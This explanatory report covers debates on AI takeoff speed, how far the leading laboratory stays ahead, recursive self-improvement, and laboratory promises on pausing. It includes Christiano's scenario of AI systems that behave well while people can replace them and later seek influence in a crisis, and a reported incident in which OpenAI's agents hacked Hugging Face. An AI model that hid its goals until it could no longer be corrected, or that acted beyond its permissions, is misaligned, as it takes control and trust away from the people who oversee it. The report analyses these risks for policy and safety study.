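1. A person takes a hard question and divides it into easier ones. Copies of an existing AI system answer these, and the person combines the results. For a city plan, one copy might estimate traffic while another checks the drainage.
2. Developers train a new system to give, quickly and on its own, the answers that the person and the copies reached together.
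3. The person then works with copies of the new system, which can handle harder parts of a question, and the developers repeat the process.

The method suits a competitive industry because it uses ordinary machine learning and changes mainly where the training examples come from. A developer could apply it to whatever design its rivals were using. The finished system also works without the person and the helpers, so most of the extra cost is in training.

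It is less clear that the method would be safe. Some questions may not divide into easier ones, and a fault in one system can pass to the next. If each round had an independent 1% chance of introducing a serious fault, 20 rounds would have about an 18% chance of introducing at least one. A system might also imitate the team well in training and then behave badly in an unfamiliar situation. Christiano treated that as a separate problem and thought it looked very hard. In 2017 he described research on amplification as almost completely empty and said nobody knew how far away a solution was.

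### Whether one project could still break away

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about *Takeoff speeds* in an online chat, after Yudkowsky wrote a long commentary on it. In MIRI's summary, Christiano thought developers already had essentially the right technology and only needed to scale it up. Yudkowsky thought nobody yet knew how to build general AI, and that the method would probably surprise people when someone found it.

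Yudkowsky thought one project could pull ahead even if there was heavy investment in AI. Other groups might all fund work close to the crucial idea, while one group spent a billion dollars on the idea itself before anyone else had spent a hundred million on it. He pointed out that governments were spending heavily on military research when a small part of that research produced the first atomic bomb. Many companies were investing in better software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, but no other team with as many people and as much computing power was attempting anything similar.

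Yudkowsky borrowed the term "secrets" from the investor Peter Thiel, who uses it for things that people could know but few yet do. In his reading, *Takeoff speeds* assumes that no secrets will be left about how to build powerful AI, and that several well-funded groups will already be working on every promising route. He accepted that some industries work like this, especially those that advance through many small improvements, but he did not see how Christiano could know that AI would become one of them.

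Christiano thought AlphaGo was a poor guide to progress in a much richer industry. Before DeepMind took up the problem, individual programmers had written some of the best Go programs, so a large laboratory could find many easy improvements. He guessed that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research in 2021, and he expected this to reach trillions before AI became powerful enough to transform the world. By then, he thought, the leading developers would have found most of the easy gains, and a newcomer would have to compete with all that the industry had learned.

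Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about self-improvement. Christiano argued that if one system could improve itself beyond control in a day, an earlier system could have done the same in a month, and would have finished first. Yudkowsky answered with his comparison to a nuclear reactor. If *k*, the further improvement from each unit of improvement, is 0.999, a first gain of one unit leads to 1,000 units in total and the process stops, but if *k* is 1.001, it never stops. Two almost equally good systems could therefore have completely different effects.

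The example supports Yudkowsky's point about thresholds, but it doesn't show that the first system to cross one would get far ahead of its rivals. At a *k* of 1.001, improvement takes about 693 rounds to double its pace. That is nearly two years if a round takes a day, which gives competitors plenty of time to cross the threshold too, but less than 12 minutes if a round takes a second. The lead therefore depends on how long a round takes and how far above 1 the first system's *k* is, and neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano had a measurement of either.

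*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* mostly sides with Christiano on this point. Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant of 2021, had probably made AI research a little easier, but superintelligence did not follow within days. Yudkowsky has to assume that further improvements in AI will add almost nothing to research for a while, and that a sudden jump will follow. The post accepts that jumps have happened in other fields but argues that predicting this one requires specific evidence.

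Yudkowsky's stronger examples were companies that keep a lead in a crowded market. The Taiwanese chip maker TSMC was ahead of competitors that were investing billions. Christiano estimated that Nvidia was selling its graphics chips for about ten times what they cost to make. He thought this was because the market had been small in earlier years, so few companies had much reason to catch up, and he predicted that the markup would shrink. Nvidia instead remained the dominant supplier of AI chips and became one of the most valuable companies in the world. This weakens the claim that money quickly closes a gap, although a lead in making chips need not produce a lead in designing AI.

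Christiano and Yudkowsky each allowed for some of what the other expected. Christiano thought it would be hard to pull ahead of rivals investing hundreds of billions of dollars, but he did not call it impossible. He said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if total spending jumped from $100 billion over the field's whole history to $1 trillion in a single year, because the money would arrive before developers had explored the cheaper options. He also expected a sudden takeoff if people refused for a long time to let AI speed up AI research and then changed their minds. Yudkowsky could imagine general AI being developed within an established industry with dozens of competitors, but he still thought everyone would die.

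That November, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed EfficientZero, a program that reportedly learned to play Atari video games from unusually little practice. Yudkowsky suggested that the result, if true, falsified Christiano's view of modern AI, because DeepMind had already put substantial effort into the same problem. A newcomer would have found something that a rich laboratory had missed. But a better way to learn video games did not let anyone dominate the industry, so the result is stronger evidence that surprises happen than that they give a developer a lasting lead.

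### Failures that need no leading system

A gradual takeoff gives people more warning, but no single group will be able to direct it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says the outcome will instead depend on competition among companies and governments. The post ends with a comment from a reader, Raemon, who found Christiano's world potentially more frightening than Yudkowsky's, reasoning that ordinary AI systems might kill everyone before a self-improving one appeared, and that any survivors would still have to deal with self-improving AI.

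Christiano described two such failures in *What failure looks like* (2019). In the first, which happens slowly, AI makes people much better at achieving whatever they can measure. A police force drives down the number of reported crimes, and a company raises its profits, in ways that increasingly depart from what anyone wanted. People can correct the early mistakes, but the economy gradually becomes too complicated for them to understand, and their reasoning loses its influence over where society is going.

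In the second failure, some systems learn to seek influence because it helps them do well in training. They behave properly while people can still replace them. Then a war or other crisis causes a few to fail, others take advantage of the confusion, and so many fail at once that people cannot recover.

This second failure requires many systems to go wrong together. If ten systems each had an independent 5% chance of failing in a crisis, the chance that all ten would fail would be about one in ten trillion. But systems with the same design and similar training data are unlikely to fail independently. Hanson was right that developers would converge on shared designs. This spread of methods keeps one project from getting far ahead, but it also makes a common fault more likely.

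In both failures, developers have not managed to align the systems they use. In their 2020 agenda, *ARCHES*, Andrew Critch and David Krueger asked what could go wrong even if each system did what its owner wanted. They divided the problem by how many people or groups give the instructions and how many AI systems carry them out.

| | One AI system | Many AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| **One person or group** | A company wants its assistant to follow instructions | A company's purchasing and sales systems have to work together |
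| **Many people or groups** | Several countries share a system and disagree about its goals | Competing companies' systems trade, bargain and react to each other |

The four cases are Critch and Krueger's, but the examples are illustrations. Most of the research in the earlier agendas belongs in the top left corner. Success there would not resolve the other three cases, because perfect obedience does not determine what a system should do when its owners disagree, and two obedient systems can serve owners who are in conflict.

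Critch developed the last case in a 2021 essay about "robust agent-agnostic processes", which lead to the same result whichever people or machines carry them out. In one of his stories, companies automate their management because competitors that wait for human decisions are too slow. These companies increasingly trade with each other. People grow richer for a time but understand less and less of what the companies are doing. The companies eventually use up resources that people need but machines do not, such as drinking water and breathable air. Stopping one company would not help, because another would take its place.

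This danger remains even if the alignment tax falls to zero. Suppose a manager has an AI that follows every instruction and costs no more than an unsafe one. If the manager takes a day to approve each contract and a rival's system signs in a second, the manager still loses business. The disadvantage now comes from keeping a person involved, and better alignment does not remove it.

Christiano doubted that Critch's story could happen if each system really served its owner. The owners do not want to suffocate, so their AI advisers would warn them and help them agree on limits. This is a serious objection to versions of the story where people don't notice the danger. It is weaker where everyone sees the danger but anyone who holds back alone would lose out to competitors. Fishing crews, for example, often know that they are overfishing but still need an enforced quota.

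Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues made a related argument about people's bargaining power in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They pointed out that economies and governments have served people partly because companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does most of this work, companies and governments lose a reason to care what people want, even if no AI ever tries to seize power. The changes also reinforce each other. A company that no longer needs workers can use its wealth to influence elections, and the new government may then do less to protect people who have lost their jobs.

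Some countries that rely on oil revenue show what this might look like. Their governments depend very little on taxing their citizens and give them little say. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that other things besides dependence on citizens help keep a government responsive, and that institutions that are strong before AI takes over most work might survive the change.

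Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, raised much the same objection to *Gradual Disempowerment* that Christiano had raised to Critch. He doubted that people would lose control in the way the paper describes if developers could make each system follow its designers' intentions at little extra cost. People who own companies and land would keep them, and they would have excellent advice on how to protect their interests. This argument applies better to owners than to everyone else. Most people have little to sell except their work, so humanity as a whole might keep control of AI while most individuals lost their influence.

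None of these works provides direct evidence that such a failure is likely. They rely on stories, historical comparisons and general claims about competition, and a critic can usually find a point at which somebody would intervene. They still show that aligning each system separately may not be enough. It is much less certain how often competition among obedient systems would lead to disaster when governments have time to respond.

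### Safety teams and public institutions

Christiano's argument implies that the companies that build AI should do the work of alignment, because an inexpensive method has to fit the way they train their systems, and only they know what it costs. His own career fit this reasoning for a time. Filan (2021), who interviewed him for a podcast, says he joined OpenAI after finishing his doctorate in 2017 and eventually ran its language model alignment team. He later moved to the Alignment Research Center, an independent organization, but kept working on aligning systems built with machine learning.

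Other laboratories set up similar teams. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* says its Alignment Science team does technical research to reduce the risk of catastrophes such as mass loss of life or permanent loss of human control. The team expects AI to have "radically transformed" the world before these risks become substantial. This expectation resembles Christiano's picture, in which the most dangerous systems arrive after many weaker ones, more than the picture of a single project that surprises everyone.

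A safety team can make its own company's systems safer and publish a method that others can afford, but it cannot make a rival use the method or stop a whole industry from removing people from its decisions. Those are jobs for legislatures, regulators, courts and international bodies. A regulator could impose the same tax on every developer, so that careful companies would not fall behind. If a safe method doubled the compute that everyone needed, and available compute doubled every six months, the whole industry would reach each level of capability six months later. The rule would have to cover foreign developers too, which is why Christiano wanted the tax to be as low as possible.

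Alignment methods that keep developers competitive could also make the regulators' work more urgent. Companies will hand over more decisions to systems they trust, so a successful safety team may speed up the automation that Critch and Kulveit worry about. Its members could warn the public about this, but their employer would still face pressure to automate as quickly as its competitors.

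## How far ahead the leading laboratory has been

Christiano expected many developers to approach powerful AI at about the same time, while Yudkowsky expected one to get far ahead of the rest. On public measures, none of the frontier laboratories, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day, has kept a long lead since early 2024, although those measures leave out unreleased models.

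### Seven weeks at the top

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines the results of 37 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead then changed hands 17 times between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and the middle of 2026. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest stay since GPT-4's, at just over three months.

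These figures are for individual models. A laboratory's lead can last longer than that of any one model, because the laboratory may release the next leading model itself. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 and the higher-scoring GPT-5.5 Pro seven weeks later.

The differences in score are also small. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6, Claude Opus 4.7 156.2 and Meta's Muse Spark 155.1. The confidence intervals overlap, so some changes in which model ranks first may be noise.

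Comparisons by human judges give similar results. On the Arena leaderboard, people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The votes are used to calculate ratings like those in chess. Stanford HAI's yearly report on AI (2026) found the top four companies within 25 points of each other in March 2026. Anthropic led with 1,503 and OpenAI was fourth with 1,481. By the usual chess formula, that 22-point gap means Anthropic wins about 53% of its comparisons with OpenAI.

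Bostrom found that the leader in earlier technology races was typically ahead by a few months to a few years. A lead of seven weeks would decide the outcome only if the takeoff were very short.

### How long copying takes

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, usually come from companies other than the leader, so the time they take to catch up roughly measures spillover. It does not measure the leader's lead over its nearest rival, which is usually another company with closed models.

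Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated this lag for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, they found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months, compared with three months in an earlier study covering 2023 to October 2025.

The estimate depends heavily on what counts as catching up. Edwards and Emberson resampled the benchmark results and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. When they required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months. The average score gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. They warned that the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks that their developers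 cannot practise on.

Other measures give lags of similar length, but don't agree on whether the gap is closing.

| Comparison | Lag or gap | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, Epoch's index | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule | Up from 3 months |
| Open and closed models, Arena ratings | 3.3% | Up from 0.5% in August 2024 |
| Open and closed models, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months | Down from 6 to 10 months |
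| Chinese and US models, Epoch's index | 7 months on average since 2023 | Between 4 and 14 months |

The cyber figure comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). It compares models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February. AISI also ran simulated attacks on whole networks. In a 32-step attack that would take an expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considered this weaker evidence because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

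This kind of lag is measured on models that rivals have already matched. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had recorded, and AISI did not claim that open models would match them as quickly. A later joint test by AISI and its American counterpart supports this caution. The Decoder reported that the open-weight Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading US models.

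### Models that laboratories keep back

Public scores can understate a lead because laboratories use models before releasing them and never release some of them. Edwards and Emberson gave safety, commercial and competitive reasons for holding a model back. Their data lists AI Co-Mathematician, a Google DeepMind system, as unreleased and without a score.

Claude Mythos Preview is a well-documented case. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the model could find software vulnerabilities by itself. Partners in its Project Glasswing were already using it to find and fix bugs, ahead of any public release. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. The timing suggests the model had large effects while most people could not use it, although other tools may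 have contributed.

Release dates misstate the lead between two laboratories only if one holds its models back longer than the other. Suppose two laboratories release equally good models on the same day, but one finished its model three months earlier and the other one month earlier. The first laboratory is two months ahead. If both had waited three months, they would be level, and the public would be three months behind both.

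Unreleased models matter most to the single-project picture because a laboratory that uses its best model for research benefits immediately, while rivals cannot buy the model or train their own on its answers.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

A local takeoff would require AI to speed up research and one laboratory to keep most of the resulting gains. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on whether AI speeds up research as almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases from the laboratories themselves.

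Automating part of the work may speed up research only modestly. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.33 times as fast. The remaining work, including experiments that have to wait for computers, limits the overall speed.

*When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) reported that the company's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used standard economic models to estimate how this affected researchers' output. If the new code was as good and as concise as the old, every model he tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He presented this as his own opinion and noted that others at METR disagreed. Progress may also not speed up by the same amount as researchers' output, because it depends on computing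 power for experiments, which writing more code does not increase. By one estimate, experiments accounted for about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024.

Self-reports can also mislead the company that collects them. METR (2026) reviewed the part on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support its conclusion. A staff survey had too few respondents, and its questions were too coarse. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

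In an outside assessment, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd concluded that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration.

### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked how strong the feedback would have to be to keep progress accelerating without more people or computers. Their main calculation follows one improvement round a loop:

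1. Developers make their algorithms 1% more efficient, so that they need about 1% less computing power to reach a given capability. This adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on Epoch's index.
2. Each extra point makes AI research more productive by some percentage, *p*.
3. Each 1% increase in research effort eventually makes algorithms about 1% more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues inferred this from the past, when both had roughly tripled each year.

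For the first 1% gain to produce another 1%, *p* has to be 1 ÷ 0.065, or about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate *p* at about 9%, based on the gains engineers have reported since coding agents appeared. At that value, each 1% gain leads to a further gain of only about 0.6%. This ratio of 0.6 corresponds to *k* in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor, and it means that a first gain of one unit grows to about 2.5 units before the process dies out.

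Cunningham and colleagues emphasise that the conclusion is tentative. They list other estimates of how fast algorithms improve, including one of tenfold a year. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7%, which a *p* of 9% would exceed. The threshold could also be higher than they calculated. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, so research effort may have more than tripled. Cunningham and colleagues also saw evidence that *p* was rising.

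Even a loop that passes the threshold might stall. AI could improve one part of the training process until nearly all the cost comes from a part it cannot improve. It might also get better at writing efficient code without getting much better at work that is harder to check.

The visible speed of progress is a poor guide to whether the threshold has been passed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a similar model in which feedback can start to amplify itself before anyone sees progress accelerate. Progress can also be rapid without such feedback, for instance because companies are buying more computers.

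None of this shows that self-improvement has become local. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an effort like Anthropic's to automate its own research, and sets the goal of an automated AI researcher. Both companies sell coding agents that rivals can use, though rivals can't buy the newest internal versions. Gains can also stay private through revenue. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a better model brings its developer more revenue, which buys more chips for the next one. A laboratory could pull ahead this way even if every research method leaked.

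### Several laboratories until one breaks away

Each picture could be right about a different period. Laboratories might stay close while people do most of the research, then move further apart once AI does it. *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes this happening. In it, a company called OpenBrain begins three to nine months ahead of its rivals. It uses its AI mainly to speed up its own research, which becomes 1.5 times as fast at first and eventually about 50 times as fast. A Chinese competitor stays close partly by stealing one of OpenBrain's models.

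The story is a more detailed version of Kokotajlo's 2019 argument that gradual progress can still leave one project in front. It also includes a large spillover, since the rival steals in one night what it could not develop in time. As fiction, the story shows how the parts might fit together, and how likely it is depends on the forecasts behind it.

In 2025 Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, examined whether AI could cause a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve their own software ever faster without more hardware. This requires software quality to more than double each time research effort doubles. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson thought this condition might well hold once AI could replace human researchers completely. Davidson and Tom Houlden later estimated a roughly 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress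 into less than one year, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

If progress went three times as fast, a laboratory seven weeks ahead would have a lead worth 21 weeks of progress at today's pace. At ten times the pace, the lead would be worth 70 weeks. A 21-week lead is smaller than the gap between US and Chinese models in many recent months, and that gap has not let anyone dominate the world. A 70-week lead is larger than any gap in Epoch's comparison of the two countries. The mixed picture therefore requires a very large acceleration, a longer lead than public scores show, or a leader that can stop its rivals from speeding up too.

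### Byrnes's case for a small project

Steven Byrnes, who had defended MIRI's original plan as the least bad option, argued in 2025 that a small team could still produce a sudden takeoff. He thought large language models would never become superintelligent, and expected the takeoff to come from a different kind of learning algorithm, closer to the human brain's, that someone would eventually find.

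Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the outer layer of the brain. He regards it as a fairly uniform learning system that let humans invent farming, science and rockets without any change to its design, which is simple enough to fit in the human genome. No one yet understands how the cortex works. Byrnes concludes that a powerful and fairly simple method remains undiscovered, and guesses that it would need about as much computing power as one gaming graphics card provides, even for training.

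Byrnes thought the takeoff would be sudden because most of the hard work would come before the method did anything impressive. Language models quickly acquire much human knowledge by imitating text, but a brain-like system would have to start from nothing, as AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. Byrnes thought that a method able to reach human understanding this way would soon pass it. He guessed that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take no more than 30 person-years of research and two calendar years. *AI 2027* assumes millions of person-years for the same stretch. Self-improvement could shorten Byrnes's takeoff but is not necessary for it.

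Christiano's reply to such arguments is that someone would already have found such a valuable method. Byrnes answered that simple ideas sometimes go unnoticed for a long time, as wheels on suitcases did. Some readers doubted that the brain's method was simple. Others pointed out that several alternatives to the transformer had matched it without clearly doing better, which suggests that most gains come from scale. The cortex is good evidence that another way of learning exists, but much weaker evidence that the method is easy to finish once someone has part of it. Byrnes's figures for computing power and research time are guesses.

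His argument also does not imply a single winner. If one graphics card is enough, he expects that tens of thousands of groups could train such a system once the method is known. The first group would stay ahead only if it finished before the others learned how the system worked, or if it kept its algorithm secret.

The short leads of today's laboratories are little evidence against this, because they concern a kind of AI that Byrnes thinks will be replaced. He also made a claim that is easier to test, that language models would never be able to start a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. If one did, he would lose his main reason for expecting a different kind of AI.

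### Observations that would favour each picture

Changes in the gaps between laboratories as they automate more of their research are more useful evidence than faster progress. Faster progress alone favours neither picture, because a whole industry can speed up together.

| What to observe | Favours a single project | Favours distributed progress |
|---|---|---|
| Time between the leader and its nearest rival | Grows from weeks to many months | Stays at weeks while progress speeds up |
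| Time for open-weight models to match a new leader | Lengthens with each generation | Stays at several months or shortens |
| Research speed inside laboratories | One speeds up and the rest do not | Several speed up within months of each other |
| The leader's best models | The leader keeps them for its own research | Customers and rivals can soon buy them |
| Source of new methods | A small team overtakes large companies with few computers | Each advance needs computers that several companies have |

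Researchers should measure these gaps in both time and capability, since a constant lag can hide a growing difference in capability.

A widening gap between public models would also be ambiguous, because the laboratory that seems to be behind might be holding back a stronger model. To rule this out, outsiders would need to know when each laboratory finished its best internal model and how much that model sped up its research. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish some of the missing figures, including how much computing power their research agents use and what share of technical advances AI produces.

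## Laboratories' promises about racing, pausing and helping a rival

A laboratory that leads by only a few weeks cannot stop for long without losing its lead. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published promises about when they would slow down or stop competing, and the terms of those promises depend on how many serious rivals each company expected.

### OpenAI's case for many AIs

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit whose donors had pledged $1 billion. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) promised to share any patents with the world and to encourage its researchers to publish their work. In *Inside OpenAI*, a Future of Life Institute interview, one of its founding members said that a very small number of laboratories and large companies such as Google were hiring many of the people doing groundbreaking research.

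OpenAI's co-chairs, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, explained their reasons to the journalist Steven Levy. Musk said that many AIs would probably be better than a few. Levy asked whether free software would also help a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that people as a group can contain the few who do harm. He expected many AIs to contain an occasional bad one in the same way, but said nothing could counteract a single AI that went wrong if it were vastly more powerful than everything else. The founders feared the result of a local takeoff and proposed to prevent it by creating as much spillover as they could.

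The blogger Scott Alexander (2015) replied within a week in *Should AI Be Open?* He imagined a careful developer, Dr. Good, racing a careless one, Dr. Amoral, who works faster because he skips the safety tests. If Dr. Good publishes everything she has learned and then stops to test her design, Dr. Amoral can download the design and switch it on. Alexander concluded that openness lets the most careless person in the world decide how fast AI advances.

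Alexander accepted that sharing would make sense if AI improved slowly and people could easily control it. But he saw little need to share in that case, because a government would notice a company becoming, say, a quarter as powerful as itself and would step in. He thought a company could overtake its government only in a very fast takeoff, which is also when sharing would do the most harm. This is a strong argument against publishing designs for dangerous systems, but a weaker one against worrying about monopoly, since a government may prefer to work with a powerful company rather than restrain it.

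OpenAI's leaders quickly accepted the essay's argument. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, sent Musk a link to the essay (Internal Tech Emails). On 2 January 2016, three weeks after the announcement, OpenAI's research director, Ilya Sutskever, conceded in an email that open publication could help someone unscrupulous build an unsafe AI if a hard takeoff occurred. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI (reproduced in Willison 2024). He thought everyone should share the benefits of the finished AI, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". In the meantime, he valued openness partly because it helped with recruitment.

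An early version of OpenAI's mission page has the same emphasis. In it, OpenAI promises to distribute the *benefits* of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as widely as possible, whereas in its founding announcement it spoke of distributing AI itself. One company could build the system and keep its design secret without breaking the later promise.

*OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) both quote OpenAI's announcement as calling for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The copy now on OpenAI's website lacks the word "safely". But Alexander quoted the version without it on 17 December 2015, so the word may have disappeared within days of the announcement, and its absence is poor evidence that OpenAI became less cautious later.

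### The promise to assist a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It worried that the last stage of development might become a race with no time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

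OpenAI's promise to stop competing and help a rival directly addresses the 2013 race model, in which fewer teams usually mean less risk. Keeping the promise would be unusual for a company, since OpenAI would be giving up the race just when it was close to winning.

The clause works best if one project is visibly ahead. If two laboratories follow the same path seven weeks apart, which was the median stay at the top of Epoch AI's index, the follower will reach a 50% chance of building AGI within two years just seven weeks after the leader does. Each can then reasonably believe it may finish first, and a third laboratory may be just behind them. The charter has no rule for choosing between several rivals that all meet the condition.

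OpenAI would also have to judge whether the condition had been met. It would need to know how good a rival's unreleased models were, forecast two years of progress, and decide whether the rival's values and precautions were good enough. No outside body makes these judgements or can enforce the result. The charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, on the grounds that policy work and safety advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. The more it succeeded, the less often it would be behind a project it had promised to help.

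OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited the clause as one of the ways the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. But the operating principles for OpenAI that Altman (2026) published that April, in *Our principles*, include no promise to stand aside. He wrote that "No AI lab can ensure a good future alone" and expected periods in which OpenAI would have to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further.

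Altman's principles fit a field with several leaders better than the charter does, because they don't require anyone to decide which project is ahead. They are also much vaguer. The charter describes what OpenAI would do and gives an example of when it would have to act, while *Our principles* gives no condition for acting and does not mention whether the charter's promise still holds.

### A pause that one company could promise alone

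Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability, such as being able to help people make biological weapons, and the safeguards that each level required. The company promised to pause if its models were about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in such a case. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, adds that the commitment covered deployment as well as development.

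Anthropic could keep this promise without anyone's help. It only had to know what its own models could do and whether its safeguards worked. Yudkowsky would have called this a local strategy, though its aim was more modest than his. The pause would keep Anthropic from causing a catastrophe but would not directly stop anyone else from causing one.

*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced Anthropic's promise on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The policy now separates what Anthropic expects to do alone from what it recommends for the industry. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, lists three situations in which competitors' behaviour affects the company's obligations.

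| What Anthropic knows | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
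| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

A model is "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling means two years' normal progress in one year. Anthropic wrote that it wanted the threshold to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement". The first row of the table therefore describes something close to Yudkowsky's local takeoff.

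Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause, as the press reported, but it did not rule pauses out. In an April revision, it made clear that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and in the July version it added that it would "strongly consider" doing so in cases outside the table.

Anthropic promises no delay when several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which may be the most common case. Nobody then has a significant lead, and not every competitor has strong safeguards. If each of five competitors independently has an 80% chance of being able to show that it has contained the risk, the chance that all five can is about 33%. Anthropic acknowledged that it would often lack the information to tell which situation it was in.

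### What one pause can achieve

Anthropic argues in its defence that the total risk depends on all developers. If a careful company stops and the others continue, those with the weakest protections determine the pace of development, and the careful company may lose its ability to do useful safety research.

Suppose the leading laboratory is seven weeks ahead and pauses for 26 weeks. Its nearest rival reaches the leader's old position in week 7 and keeps going. The pause delays the frontier by at most seven weeks, and the former leader restarts 19 weeks behind. If a laboratory in third place pauses, the frontier may not slow at all.

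A laboratory that pauses can still reduce the danger it poses itself. If ten laboratories each have an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, removing one lowers the combined risk only from 40% to 37%. With three laboratories, removing one lowers it from 14% to just under 10%, a reduction of almost a third. The value of one laboratory's restraint therefore depends heavily on how many others could do the same damage, and on whether they become less careful when it drops out.

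Critics reply that every laboratory can use Anthropic's argument. Each can justify continuing by pointing to the others, so all of them may do something that none would have done alone. Unconditional promises were meant to stop laboratories from reasoning this way. According to Semafor, an Anthropic board member defended the new policy as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens when he heard them. A company that expects commercial pressure to distort its judgement has a similar reason to bind itself in advance.

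Anthropic also changed the promise before it needed to. According to the July policy, a situation in which a careful company stops while careless ones go ahead "has not yet arisen". Announcing the exception early is more honest than breaking a promise later, but competitors also learn from it that they can't expect Anthropic to hold back first.

Anthropic's position is stronger for long pauses than for short ones. A leading company that pauses for no longer than its lead may lose that lead but does not fall behind, and the time may be enough to repair a specific fault. OpenAI paused in July 2026, after its agents had hacked Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports Altman's statement that the incident had forced the company to pause its own model training. Some pauses are therefore possible despite competition, whose main effect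 is to make companies unwilling to promise a pause when they cannot foresee its length.

### Asking to slow down together

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request for help building tools to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories wrote that AI companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of AI development.

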